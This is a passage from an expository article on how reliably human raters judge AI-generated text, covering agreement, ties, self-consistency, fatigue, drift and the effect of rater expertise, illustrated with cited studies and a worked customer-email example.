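Lv and colleagues deliberately chose difficult comparisons. They kept only the two best reports for each question, because a pair with an obvious winner would be of little use for training their program. When asked to choose directly, GPT-5 matched the experts' majority choice on just 60% of the test pairs. Their 71.4% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for comparisons between two good outputs, but it is probably too low for comparisons between a good output and a bad one.

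Subasic and colleagues included two kinds of easy item as a check, a randomly chosen line and a paraphrase of the human writer's line. Raters agreed most on these, and agreed about equally on lines from each of the real models. In pilot studies, the researchers had asked which of two lines was more reasonable, but raters struggled to choose when both made sense. The researchers switched to a yes/no question because they concluded that forced comparisons would add noise and reduce agreement.

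The usual advice is to have raters compare texts rather than score them, which removes the effect of a rater's severity. But raters then have to choose between texts even when the differences may be too small to notice. Two versions of one company's model, fine-tuned on slightly different examples, are likely to produce many such pairs.

Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests, sometimes with whole phrases in common. When two responses both compare time to a river, a rater has to choose between them mostly on small differences in wording.

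### How specific the instructions are

Detailed instructions can prevent disagreements about what the question means. For example, Wang and colleagues told their raters that an analysis loses the comparison if it makes an objectively wrong inference about a character's feelings, whatever its other merits. Without that rule, one rater might forgive the mistake in an otherwise good analysis, while another might not.

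In a pilot study, models explained a character's thinking in free form, and raters had trouble finding the parts relevant to each question. The researchers then also required models to sort their inferences under headings such as emotions, intentions and beliefs, so that raters could compare inferences of the same kind.

Subasic and colleagues also gave long instructions, but parts of them were unclear, and kappa was only 0.33. The explanation of the lowest style score includes the phrase "conveys equal information", which appears to belong to the content question. The reasonableness question combines several faults, so a line can fail for being rude, off topic or too wordy. Two raters who notice the same extra sentence can easily disagree about whether it makes the line too wordy.

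None of these studies is a controlled test, which would give two groups of raters the same texts with different instructions. Comparing kappas across the studies can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the texts and answer options also differ.

Specific rules can also produce agreement that ordinary readers wouldn't share. Wang and colleagues instructed raters to reject a compromise that solves a problem now but makes the character look weak and causes trouble later. Raters who follow that rule will agree more often, but some readers would still prefer the compromise.

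### Whether ties are allowed

A tie option can push agreement in either direction. Take 100 pairs, of which 60 have a clear winner that both raters pick and 40 are too close to call:

| How the raters handle the 40 close pairs | Agreements on all 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| They must choose, and choose at random | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| Both call all of them ties | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| Each calls a random half of them ties and guesses the rest | 60 + 15 = 75 |

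Allowing ties helps raters agree if they have a similar sense of how small a difference must be to count as a tie. Otherwise, one rater may call a tie where another picks a winner. Most of the mismatches between the person and the automated grader in the study by Li and colleagues were of this kind.

Lv and colleagues decided against ties after pilot studies in which tie votes piled up on borderline pairs and made those pairs the noisiest part of the data. Forcing a choice makes the data tidier but hides which choices were guesses. In the example above, a single rater who must always pick a winner will produce 100 verdicts that look firm, but 40 of them will be meaningless. With only one rater, it is safer to allow ties, or at least to ask how confident she is.

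### Carelessness, ambiguity and taste

Two raters may give different answers because one was careless, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things from a text. A company can replace a careless rater and rewrite an ambiguous question, but removing differences of taste from the data would give it a false picture of its readers.

Carelessness surely accounts for some of the disagreement in the research-report study, but a rough calculation suggests it is unlikely to be the main cause. If every pair had one right answer and experts missed it only through carelessness, they would have to err on about 17% of judgments to produce 71.4% agreement. That is a lot for people who were advised to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, were limited to 30 pairs a day, and had any judgment that took under three minutes checked. The error rate would also have to rise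 from about 14% on legal reports to about 20% on reports about the arts.

The usual checks for carelessness can't distinguish it from a difference in values. Lv and colleagues mixed in pairs they had already labelled, and paused and retrained any expert who matched fewer than 80% of those labels. Both inattentive experts and attentive ones who value different things would fail this check. Wang and colleagues discarded a rater's work from a batch when fewer than 75% of the sampled judgments passed an internal expert's review. Such checks make the remaining raters more alike in taste as well as in diligence, so the published figures may overstate how much ordinary readers would agree.

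When a question is broad, it is hard to tell whether raters disagree because the question is ambiguous or because their tastes differ. Lv and colleagues asked experts for an overall preference based on how well a report answered the question and how useful, complete and coherent it was. They set no fixed weights for these qualities because they wanted to learn how people trade them off, and gave only an order of priority for cases where the qualities conflicted. If one expert chooses the fuller report and another the clearer one, they may have read the instructions differently or may value different things. The same difficulty applies to the company's question, "Is the new version worse?", which is even vaguer.

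Subasic and colleagues instead treat disagreement as a measure of an item's difficulty. They found that an automated judge matched the raters' most common answer far more often when the raters were unanimous. On yes/no judgments, it matched that answer for about 76% of the most contested items and 93% of the unanimous ones. Careless raters could produce the same pattern, though, because a careless mistake is much less likely to determine the most common answer when five people agree.

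The clearest sign that raters' tastes really differ would be strong preferences on both sides of a pair of texts, with few votes in the middle. Jiang and colleagues' scale can show this because it separates strong preferences from weak ones. Many weak preferences and ties would instead suggest that the two texts were about equally good and that much of the disagreement came from guessing.

A forced choice between two texts, without a confidence rating, doesn't show whether the rater was guessing. Showing her the same pairs again would help, because a rater who was guessing would change her choice about half the time.

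## How one rater's judgments change: repeats, fatigue and drift

A rater who judges the same item twice will sometimes give different answers. Self-consistency is how often her answers match, and a company can measure it with only one rater.

### Hiding the repeats

To measure self-consistency, the company repeats some items without telling the rater which ones. Suppose the employee with the customer emails is comparing 100 pairs of old and new replies. The company picks 30 pairs at random and gives each a new number so that she can't recognise it by its label. It swaps the left and right replies, shows each pair again much later, and counts how often she picks the same reply both times. Zamaraeva and colleagues also hid repeats among their examples of "rather than".

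A rater who always picks the reply on the left would seem consistent if every repeat kept the original order. Swapping the sides reveals the habit, because she would then pick the other reply every time.

The time between a rater's first and second judgments of the same text is a compromise. After ten minutes, she may remember an odd phrase and repeat her answer from memory, which makes her look more consistent than she is. If the gap is a month, her standards may have changed, so a different answer could reflect a momentary slip, drift or both.

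The direction of a rater's changes helps to distinguish wavering on close cases from a shift in her standards. Suppose she marks each reply "pass" or "flag" and changes her answer on 10 of 40 repeated replies. If five of the changes are from pass to flag and five are the reverse, she is wavering on close cases. If nine are from pass to flag, she has probably become stricter, because someone equally likely to change in either direction would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

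Thirty repeated items give only a rough estimate of a rater's self-consistency. If she gives the same judgment both times on 24 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

### Two recent measurements

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model had facts about the participant when it wrote one answer but not the other. Participants could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

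| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±13 points |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±18 points |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±11 points |

The margins in the table treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but only ten people made them, so the real uncertainty is larger than the margins show. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although it would be surprising if strong preferences weren't repeated more often. Because of this gap, the researchers kept only the strong preferences when they trained and tested a program to predict people's choices.

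The count of 51 is also strict, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat, just as switching sides does. In the main data, participants called 18% of pairs about the same. Someone who answered at random the second time, but still chose "about the same" for 18% of pairs, would pick the original side 41% of the time. The result for slight preferences is therefore further above chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

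These pairs may have been easier to judge consistently than most, because the researchers used a language model to select those whose answers differed most in substance. But people's views on whether a chatbot should bring up their job or diet may change more from day to day than their views of a customer email.

Raters looked much steadier in another study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight people scored how alike pairs of chatbot answers were, from 1 to 5. They gave an overall score in one round and, the next day, separate scores for meaning and form (layout, structure and style of wording). In each round, every rater saw three pairs a second time, with the sides swapped and at least 12 items in between. This gave 24 repeats for each kind of score, and no score moved by more than one point.

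Much of the contrast comes from how the two studies measured consistency. In the memory study, a one-point move on the scale, from "slightly better" to "about the same", would have counted as a failure. Qiu and colleagues' raters gave exactly the same score on 16 of the 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Those rates of 67% to 79% are not far from the memory study's 68%.

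The gap between showings also differed. The raters judged more than 80 items in about an hour, so a gap of 12 items lasted roughly nine minutes, and some raters may still have remembered their first answer.

Finally, they were judging similarity, and their instructions told them to ignore which answer was better. A rater can check whether two texts look alike by comparing them, but which one she thinks is better depends on what she wants from them, and that may change. If this difference holds for the customer emails, the employee should be more consistent in saying that the replies share a structure than in saying that they are worse.

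### Self-consistency as a limit on agreement

Qiu and colleagues also measured agreement between raters. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the kind of score. In 24 repeats, one rater was always within a point of her own earlier score. Most of the large disagreements therefore seem to have come from lasting differences between people rather than momentary slips, although 24 repeats can't rule out an occasional large change.

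Raters repeated their own scores for meaning at least as reliably as their other scores, but they agreed with each other less about meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) than about form (0.61). Raters apparently had fairly settled but different ideas of what counts as saying the same thing.

For a choice between two texts, simple arithmetic can separate slips from lasting differences. Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair but accidentally reports the opposite some of the time, and that all raters slip equally often. Let $S$ be how often a rater matches herself, $A$ how often two raters agree, and $T$ how often their settled preferences match. Then

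$$2A - 1 = (2S - 1)(2T - 1)$$

If the employee and a colleague each match their own earlier judgments 85% of the time and agree with each other 70% of the time, $T$ is 0.79, meaning they would agree on 79% of the pairs if neither made slips. Slips therefore account for 9 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement, and lasting differences for the other 21. But if each matched their own judgments only 70% of the time and they still agreed with each other 70% of the time, $T$ would be 1. They would have the same preferences, and the company could find those preferences by asking either person to judge each pair several times.

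The formula also implies that two such raters can't agree with each other more often than each agrees with herself. The experts in the research-report study agreed on 71.4% of pairs, so they would probably repeat their own judgments on those pairs at least that often. This estimate is rough because real raters slip more often on close pairs than on clear ones.

### Repeats months apart

Some parts of a judgment may stay more consistent than others over longer gaps. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven narrative functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

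Between readings, the expert was fairly consistent about where segments began (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73) but much less consistent about how to label them (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the inconsistent labels. Some of the change was in timing, because in two of the myths the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before.

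The two kappas measure slightly different things. Renaming one long segment changes the label on many lines, while moving its start affects only a line or two. Shvets suggests that stable boundaries with shifting labels are a sign of human reading, and that this pattern could help detect machine-made labels presented as human ones. The suggestion rests on one reader of three ancient myths, which is very little evidence.

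The result suggests checking whether the employee's reasons stay the same, as well as her yes/no flags. She might flag the same replies each time but give different reasons, such as "templated" in March and "cold" in June. If the company repeats only the flags, it will miss this change, which would matter if it planned to fix the fault she named.

### Changes with a direction

Unlike momentary slips, tiredness, practice and drift can push judgments one way for a while. When a log records the time of each judgment, they should leave different traces:

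| | Within a session | After a break | Over many sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Judgments become less accurate | Accuracy recovers | No lasting change |
| Practice | Judgments become quicker and steadier | The gains remain | Improvement levels off |
| Drift | The change is usually too small to notice | The change remains | Standards keep moving |

Real logs are messier than this, since a rater can gain practice and grow tired in the same afternoon.

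### Fatigue

Fatigue is easiest to measure where each item has a right answer. For *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (2014), Ling, Mollaun and Xi had 72 raters score about 14,000 recorded answers from the speaking section of the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. They checked the raters' accuracy on the 5,446 answers that already had a "true" score.

The raters worked under four schedules, which varied the length of the daily shift and of the sessions between breaks. Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more productive, more accurate and more consistent. Raters were most accurate and consistent on a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

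A rater can pass attention checks and still become less accurate during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes nine people who sorted small photographs into categories such as cat or truck. All nine passed the official attention checks, even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers picked these nine because their accuracy fell, so the finding doesn't show how common such declines are. In a large pool, a few people will also do worse in the second half by luck.

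Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. The radiologists correctly passed 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so they raised more false alarms later. If tiredness caused the increase, and if it affects readers of text in the same way, a tired rater might flag more replies rather than let more faults through.

The employee read sixty replies in an afternoon. If she flagged more of the last thirty than the first thirty, she may have been tired, or she may have started to recognise a template, which takes more than one example. A break would help to separate the two explanations. If she flags fewer replies after the break, she was probably tired before it, since she would still remember the template.

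### Practice

Raters usually become faster with practice, and they may also become more accurate. An older example comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Nine full-time raters judged whether a source document fully supported what a model had written. The researchers trained them with a pilot in which they had to justify every answer, followed by rounds of feedback. The raters then got quicker during the main work:

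| Type of text | Average time at the start | Average time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 137 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Summaries of news articles | 308 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Descriptions of tables | 238 seconds | 194 seconds |

A project lead also checked samples of their work. For summaries, the share that passed rose from 67% to 87%, then 94%, and then stayed at 100%. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the rise to raters learning the guidelines, which is plausible, but the 67% is based on only about five judgments and the 87% on about twenty. The share that passed began at 100% for both conversation and tables, and ended at 97% for conversation and 94% for tables.

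These checks measured whether the raters' work satisfied their own project lead, not whether the raters agreed more with each other. Some evidence on agreement comes from a speech-scoring study, Davis (2014), in which 20 experienced English teachers scored TOEFL speaking answers before training and in three sessions afterwards, over about three weeks. Their agreement rose after the training, so their earlier experience had evidently not given them a common standard for this test.

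The company can reduce the effect of practice by giving the employee a warm-up set and discarding those scores. It can also show her the first twenty replies again at the end. If her scores for those replies change much more than her scores for other repeated replies, she was probably still working out what she thought when she first scored them.

Speed is a poor guide by itself, because practised raters and careless raters both go faster. The next study makes this plain.

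### Drift across days

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students for about ten weeks as they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. People wrote these tweets and the labels were about emotion, so the study doesn't measure how raters judge the quality of generated text. But it recorded the exact time of every label, which most evaluations don't do.

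Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the last. This is Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 20% when there are five labels, so raw agreement between two raters fell from about 94% to 68%. The raters hardly used two of the labels, so true chance agreement was nearer 38%. Correcting for this would lower the last batch's kappa to about 0.5.

The study's overall kappa was 0.76, which is conventionally called "excellent", but this figure doesn't show how far agreement had dropped.

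Meanwhile, the raters' runs of identical labels grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training set to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two raters and weaker for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues see this as a sign that the raters were labelling without much thought.

Run length is a useful signal because the company could calculate it from one rater's log. But it also depends on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, the average run is about

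$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of label $k$. The final labels were about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 with no autopilot at all. If neutral rose to 60%, negative fell to 30% and positive to 10%, the average would be 1.85. The growth in the study could therefore reflect a change in the tweets, or a growing habit of choosing "neutral". A better test would shuffle each rater's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs were longer than the shuffled ones.

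The raters' speed did not predict when their agreement would fall. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. The largest fall in agreement came between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

Agreement was closely related to how far apart in time the three raters had labelled the same tweet:

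| Time between the first and last rater | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Drift could explain part of this, since people who work on different days may apply different standards. But later batches were also more spread out in time, partly because the students had coursework deadlines, so the time gap may reflect tiredness or lack of interest. Drift is also unlikely to explain a fall in agreement from 0.98 to 0.80 within an hour. The tool hid each rater's labels from the others, but three people who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and discussing it.

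Agreement between raters measures drift only indirectly. A falling kappa doesn't show which rater changed, and kappa could have stayed high if all three raters had become stricter at the same rate.

### What exam scoring adds

Exam boards have studied drift for much longer, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on the day someone read the essay. Some also use only one rater per item. In the AP English Literature exam, which American high-school students can take for college credit, each essay received one rating. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, found a way to study changes in these raters without scoring every essay twice.

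Before scoring began, a panel of very experienced raters chose some benchmark essays and agreed on a score for each. During the live scoring, the researchers gave copies to all the raters and recorded when raters started and finished each packet of essays. Since everyone scored the benchmarks, the researchers could compare raters who had no other essays in common.

They looked for changes in severity, accuracy and use of the scale. A rater's accuracy and use of the scale can change while her average score stays the same. For example, if she gradually stops giving very high and very low scores, her average will be the same as before, but her scores will separate good essays from bad ones less well.

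Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, developed statistics for detecting changes in a rater's scoring over time and tried them on ratings from the 2002 AP exams. Some raters' accuracy changed as the scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders scoring English essays. The groups had similar accuracy and changed in similar ways over time, but individual raters varied significantly from one time to another, so a stable group average is weak evidence that any one rater is stable.

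This is also a reason to be cautious about reassuring results from large testing programmes. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that between rounds of testing, scores in mathematics were fairly stable and raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

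Measurement Incorporated is a test-scoring company, so it benefits from a low estimate of drift, but the estimate is believable because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel across many raters and questions. When there is only one rater, no other raters' changes can offset that rater's drift.

The benchmark method would still work with one rater. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes it as a common practice. Organisers mix expert-scored responses into the live work and use the results to decide whether to retrain a rater, rescore her work or dismiss her. The company has no expert scores, but it can ask the employee to score the same set of old replies every week and look at the average change in her scores.

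The company would need quite a large set of replies to detect drift in the rater's standards. Suppose her score for a given reply typically varies by about 0.6 points between weeks even when her standards are stable. With 20 replies, the 95% margin for the average change is about 0.26 points, so a drift of 0.3 would only just be noticeable. With 50 replies, the margin is about 0.17. She would also start to recognise the replies after a few weeks, so the company should replace some of them each time.

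### When faults become rare

A rater's standard can also shift because the mix of texts changes. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people coloured dots one at a time and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they had been warned that blue dots would become rarer. The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer.

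Something similar could happen at the company as it improves its model. Suppose that in week one, 30 of every 100 replies open with the stock thanks and apology, and the employee flags all 30 as templated. By week four, only 5 do. She flags those, but also 15 that merely close with an invitation to write again, a kind of reply she let through in week one. Her flags have fallen from 30 to 20, but by her original standard they would have fallen to 5, so she has missed most of the improvement.

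This can happen even when she isn't tired or careless, and she might sincerely say that her standard hasn't changed. The company could detect the change with repeats. If it slips some of the week-one replies into her week-four queue, she will flag some that she once passed.

The strength of the effect for customer emails is uncertain, since most of the experiments used simple pictures. The research proposals are the closest comparison, because people had to read them and judge their content.

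### Mixing the order

Suppose the company asks the employee to score 60 replies from system A in week one and 60 from system B in week two. The two systems are equally good, and by her week-one standard both would average 3.6 out of 5. Over the weekend, she becomes 0.3 points harsher. The company could instead mix the two sets, so that she scores 30 replies from each system every week:

| Design | System | Week one | Week two | Average |
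|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system per week | A | 3.6 | – | 3.60 |
| | B | – | 3.3 | 3.30 |
| Both systems every week | A | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.45 |
| | B | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.45 |

B appears to be 0.3 points worse if the rater scores one system per week. If scores for individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.59 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. With four times as many replies, the interval would narrow to −0.44 to −0.16, and the false difference would look more certain.

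Mixing the replies removes the false difference by applying her harsher standard equally to both systems, but a simple shuffle does this only approximately. If 35 of A's replies and 25 of B's fell in week one, A would still score 0.05 points higher. The company can avoid this by assigning 30 replies from each system to each week and shuffling them within the week. If her standards might change faster than that, it can balance and shuffle the replies within each day instead.

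The average of 3.45 still contains half of the drift. That doesn't affect the comparison between A and B, but it would affect a comparison with last month's scores or with a rule such as "release the model if it averages 3.5". Both systems would pass that rule by her week-one standard but fail it on the mixed scores.

Changing the order of the replies also doesn't remove a rater's lasting preference for one system. Hiding which system wrote each reply may not help much when the text is templated, because she will soon recognise system B by its opening sentence.

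Comparing replies side by side removes the effect of a rater's severity, but not the effect of a change in what she values. If she prefers fuller replies in week one and shorter ones in week two, her overall preference will be an average of those two standards.

If the company mixes A's and B's replies to remove drift, it also makes the templates she complained about harder to notice. Repetition is visible only across many replies, and a reader who sees B's replies scattered among A's meets the stock phrases half as often.

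It could instead show her blocks of ten replies, each block from one system, and ask about each block as a whole. The order A, B, B, A cancels steady drift. If she becomes 0.1 points harsher with each block, A's two blocks lose 0 and 0.3 points and B's lose 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.15 for both. But if she suddenly became 0.3 points harsher after the first block and stayed there, B would look 0.15 points worse than A. Using more blocks, in random order, makes a large error of this kind less likely.

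Blocks also let us check whether her dislike of the template grows as she reads more of it. If B's scores fall from one block to the next while A's stay level, she may be getting tired of B in particular, since becoming harsher overall would lower A's scores too.

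## How expertise changes the verdict

Two perfectly consistent raters can still reach opposite verdicts because they have learned to look for different things. In one large comparison, people with graduate training in creative writing preferred human prose to prose written by language models, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose.

### Trained and general readers

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master of fine arts programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style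 and an outline of the content.

This gave 150 pairs, each with one human excerpt and one from a model. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, as did 19 general readers from a pool of 516 college graduates. No writer judged their own work, and no one was told which excerpt was which. Both groups chose the better-written excerpt and, with the author's original passage alongside, the one closer to the author's style.

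On quality, the odds ratio for choosing the AI text was 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the general readers. A value below 1 favours the human text and a value above 1 favours the AI. These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them, because the study divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. If readers choose the AI text a share $p$ of the time, then

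$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI text about 27% of the time. Reading the ratio as ordinary odds would give 12%. The table converts all the ratios this way, and the results for the fine-tuned models match the percentages that Chakrabarty and colleagues published.

| | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI text chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | AI text chosen |
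|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, trained readers | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, trained readers | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

A study of prompted models with one trained rater would therefore probably have concluded that the human writers were better, while one with a single general reader could easily have concluded the opposite.

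The trained readers also agreed with each other much more, with a kappa for quality of 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers. Two trained readers would pick the same excerpt about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance. Two general readers would do so about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers because their tastes vary. Carelessness may also have lowered agreement. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need more than two minutes to read two 300-word excerpts, so this would exclude only the most blatant skimmers. Readers also had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which should have discouraged random clicking.

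### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

Both groups now preferred the AI text. Trained readers chose it 58% of the time on quality, up from 27%, but this was a slight preference, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. Their preference on style was much stronger. General readers, who already favored the AI text, now favored it more. The first result therefore shows that experts preferred human writing to what these models produced from a prompt, not that they prefer human writing in general.

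The prompted and fine-tuned tests also used different sets of authors and models, which might explain some of the change. But when Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two conditions author by author, pooling both groups of readers, the preference for AI text rose with fine-tuning for 24 of the 30 authors on quality and 29 on style.

Trained readers' agreement about quality rose to 0.67, while their agreement about style fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The 90 pairs behind the 0.67 used only 30 AI excerpts, each paired with three human ones. One very good or very bad AI excerpt could determine the judgments in three pairs, so the figure is less certain than it would be with 90 different AI excerpts.

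Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of machine-like habits such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, a high detection score cut the odds that a trained reader would choose an excerpt for quality by a factor of about 7.5. This is almost exactly the inverse of the original odds ratio (1/0.13 is 7.7) and isn't separate evidence, because Pangram never flagged a human excerpt and its score was therefore little more than a label for who wrote the text.

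The evidence on clichés is more direct but modest. Clichés accounted for 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices. All three style features the researchers measured together accounted for 25%, so most of what the trained readers disliked remains unidentified.

### A second paper with the same experts

Two of the same researchers, Chakrabarty and Dhillon, published *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* in January 2026. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of prompted cases and AI writing in 62% of fine-tuned ones. These expert judgments are almost certainly the same data as in the earlier paper, so they count as one finding. Both papers describe 28 writers, 50 authors, 150 prompted pairs and 90 fine-tuned pairs, and they give the same ethics approval number and matching kappas for the experts.

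The percentages differ because the 2026 paper counts the majority vote of three experts on each pair. The majority chose the human text on 83% of pairs, while individual experts chose it about 73% of the time. The lower figure is the relevant one for a single expert's judgment.

The 2026 paper has 131 general readers, five for each pair, and doesn't say whether any of them were also among the 516. Most of the five chose the AI text in 56% of prompted pairs and 69% of fine-tuned ones, close to the earlier results. Because they judged the same excerpts, their choices don't show whether the result would hold for other writing.

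Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 general readers compared unlabeled human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers, but they showed a similarly small preference for AI text.

### What trained readers notice

Readers' explanations suggest that experts and general readers were looking for different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often praised a text for flowing well or being easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and rhythm.

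One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. That is a fair complaint about readability but a poor guide to whether the imitation worked.

Experts sometimes picked out the same detail independently. Two faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two others singled out the image of a blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed. The researchers chose these examples, so they show that experts can give the same reason but not how often they do.

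In interviews with 21 of the experts, the researchers revealed which texts were AI-generated. Several experts said they had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. One writer admitted to judging mainly on readability and worried about having picked easier writing over something more original. But the interviews were likely to bring out doubts, because the researchers had prepared only pairs in which the AI text had won, ten of them against the writer's own work.

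Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for differences between readers without relying on their explanations. They combined five collections of stories, with 1,471 texts and 101 raters, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotion. Their starting point was that a reader's liking for a text is a weighted sum of its features:

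$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_f w_{jf}\,x_{if}$$

Here $x_{if}$ is how much of feature $f$ text $i$ has, and $w_{jf}$ is how much reader $j$ cares about it. A made-up example shows how two careful readers can disagree without either making a mistake:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4 | 2 |
| Development of themes | 2 | 4 |
| Score from a reader who weights them 0.7 and 0.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Score from a reader who weights them 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

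In practice, Marco and colleagues used a more flexible model than a weighted sum. For each rater, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the rater had scored higher, and recorded which features most affected its predictions. They then grouped raters with similar results.

The raters fell into two groups. In the first, mainly business students and online workers, readability, sentence structure and range of vocabulary best predicted the raters' choices. In the second, mainly critics and professional writers, choices depended more on themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were split between the groups.

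This fits the experts' explanations, but the groups read different stories. The business students compared ordinary people's film synopses with those of a small language model. One set of critics compared GPT-4 with Patricio Pron, an established novelist, and another compared stories by several models with stories from *The New Yorker*. A feature can only predict a rater's choices if it varies among the texts she reads, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories. The studies also included only 13 critics and professional writers. A stronger test would give both groups the same stories, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did.

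### Craft, subject knowledge and familiarity with AI

"Expert" can mean someone who writes well, someone who knows the subject, or someone who has read a lot of AI text. At the company with the customer emails, these might be three different people:

| Expertise | Who might have it | What this person might notice in a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Writing craft | A copy-editor | The apology is wordy and the second step repeats the first |
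| Subject knowledge | A refunds clerk | The refund deadline is wrong |
| Familiarity with AI text | Someone who edits chatbot drafts every day | The opening is one that the model uses constantly |

A copy-editor might praise a well-written reply that gives the wrong deadline, and a clerk might pass a correct reply that reads badly. Calling either of them just "an expert rater" would hide what the rating covers.

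Some qualities take more expertise to judge than others. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which online workers struggled to judge whether a text was useful or repeated itself. The study recommended experts for those two qualities, but considered online workers suitable for others if researchers interpret the results carefully.

Subject knowledge helps a rater most when a text makes checkable claims. Legal knowledge, for example, doesn't help a rater judge whether a letter sounds cold. Lv and colleagues cited checkable claims to explain why their experts agreed more about legal reports than about reports on the arts.

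### Recognising AI text is a different task

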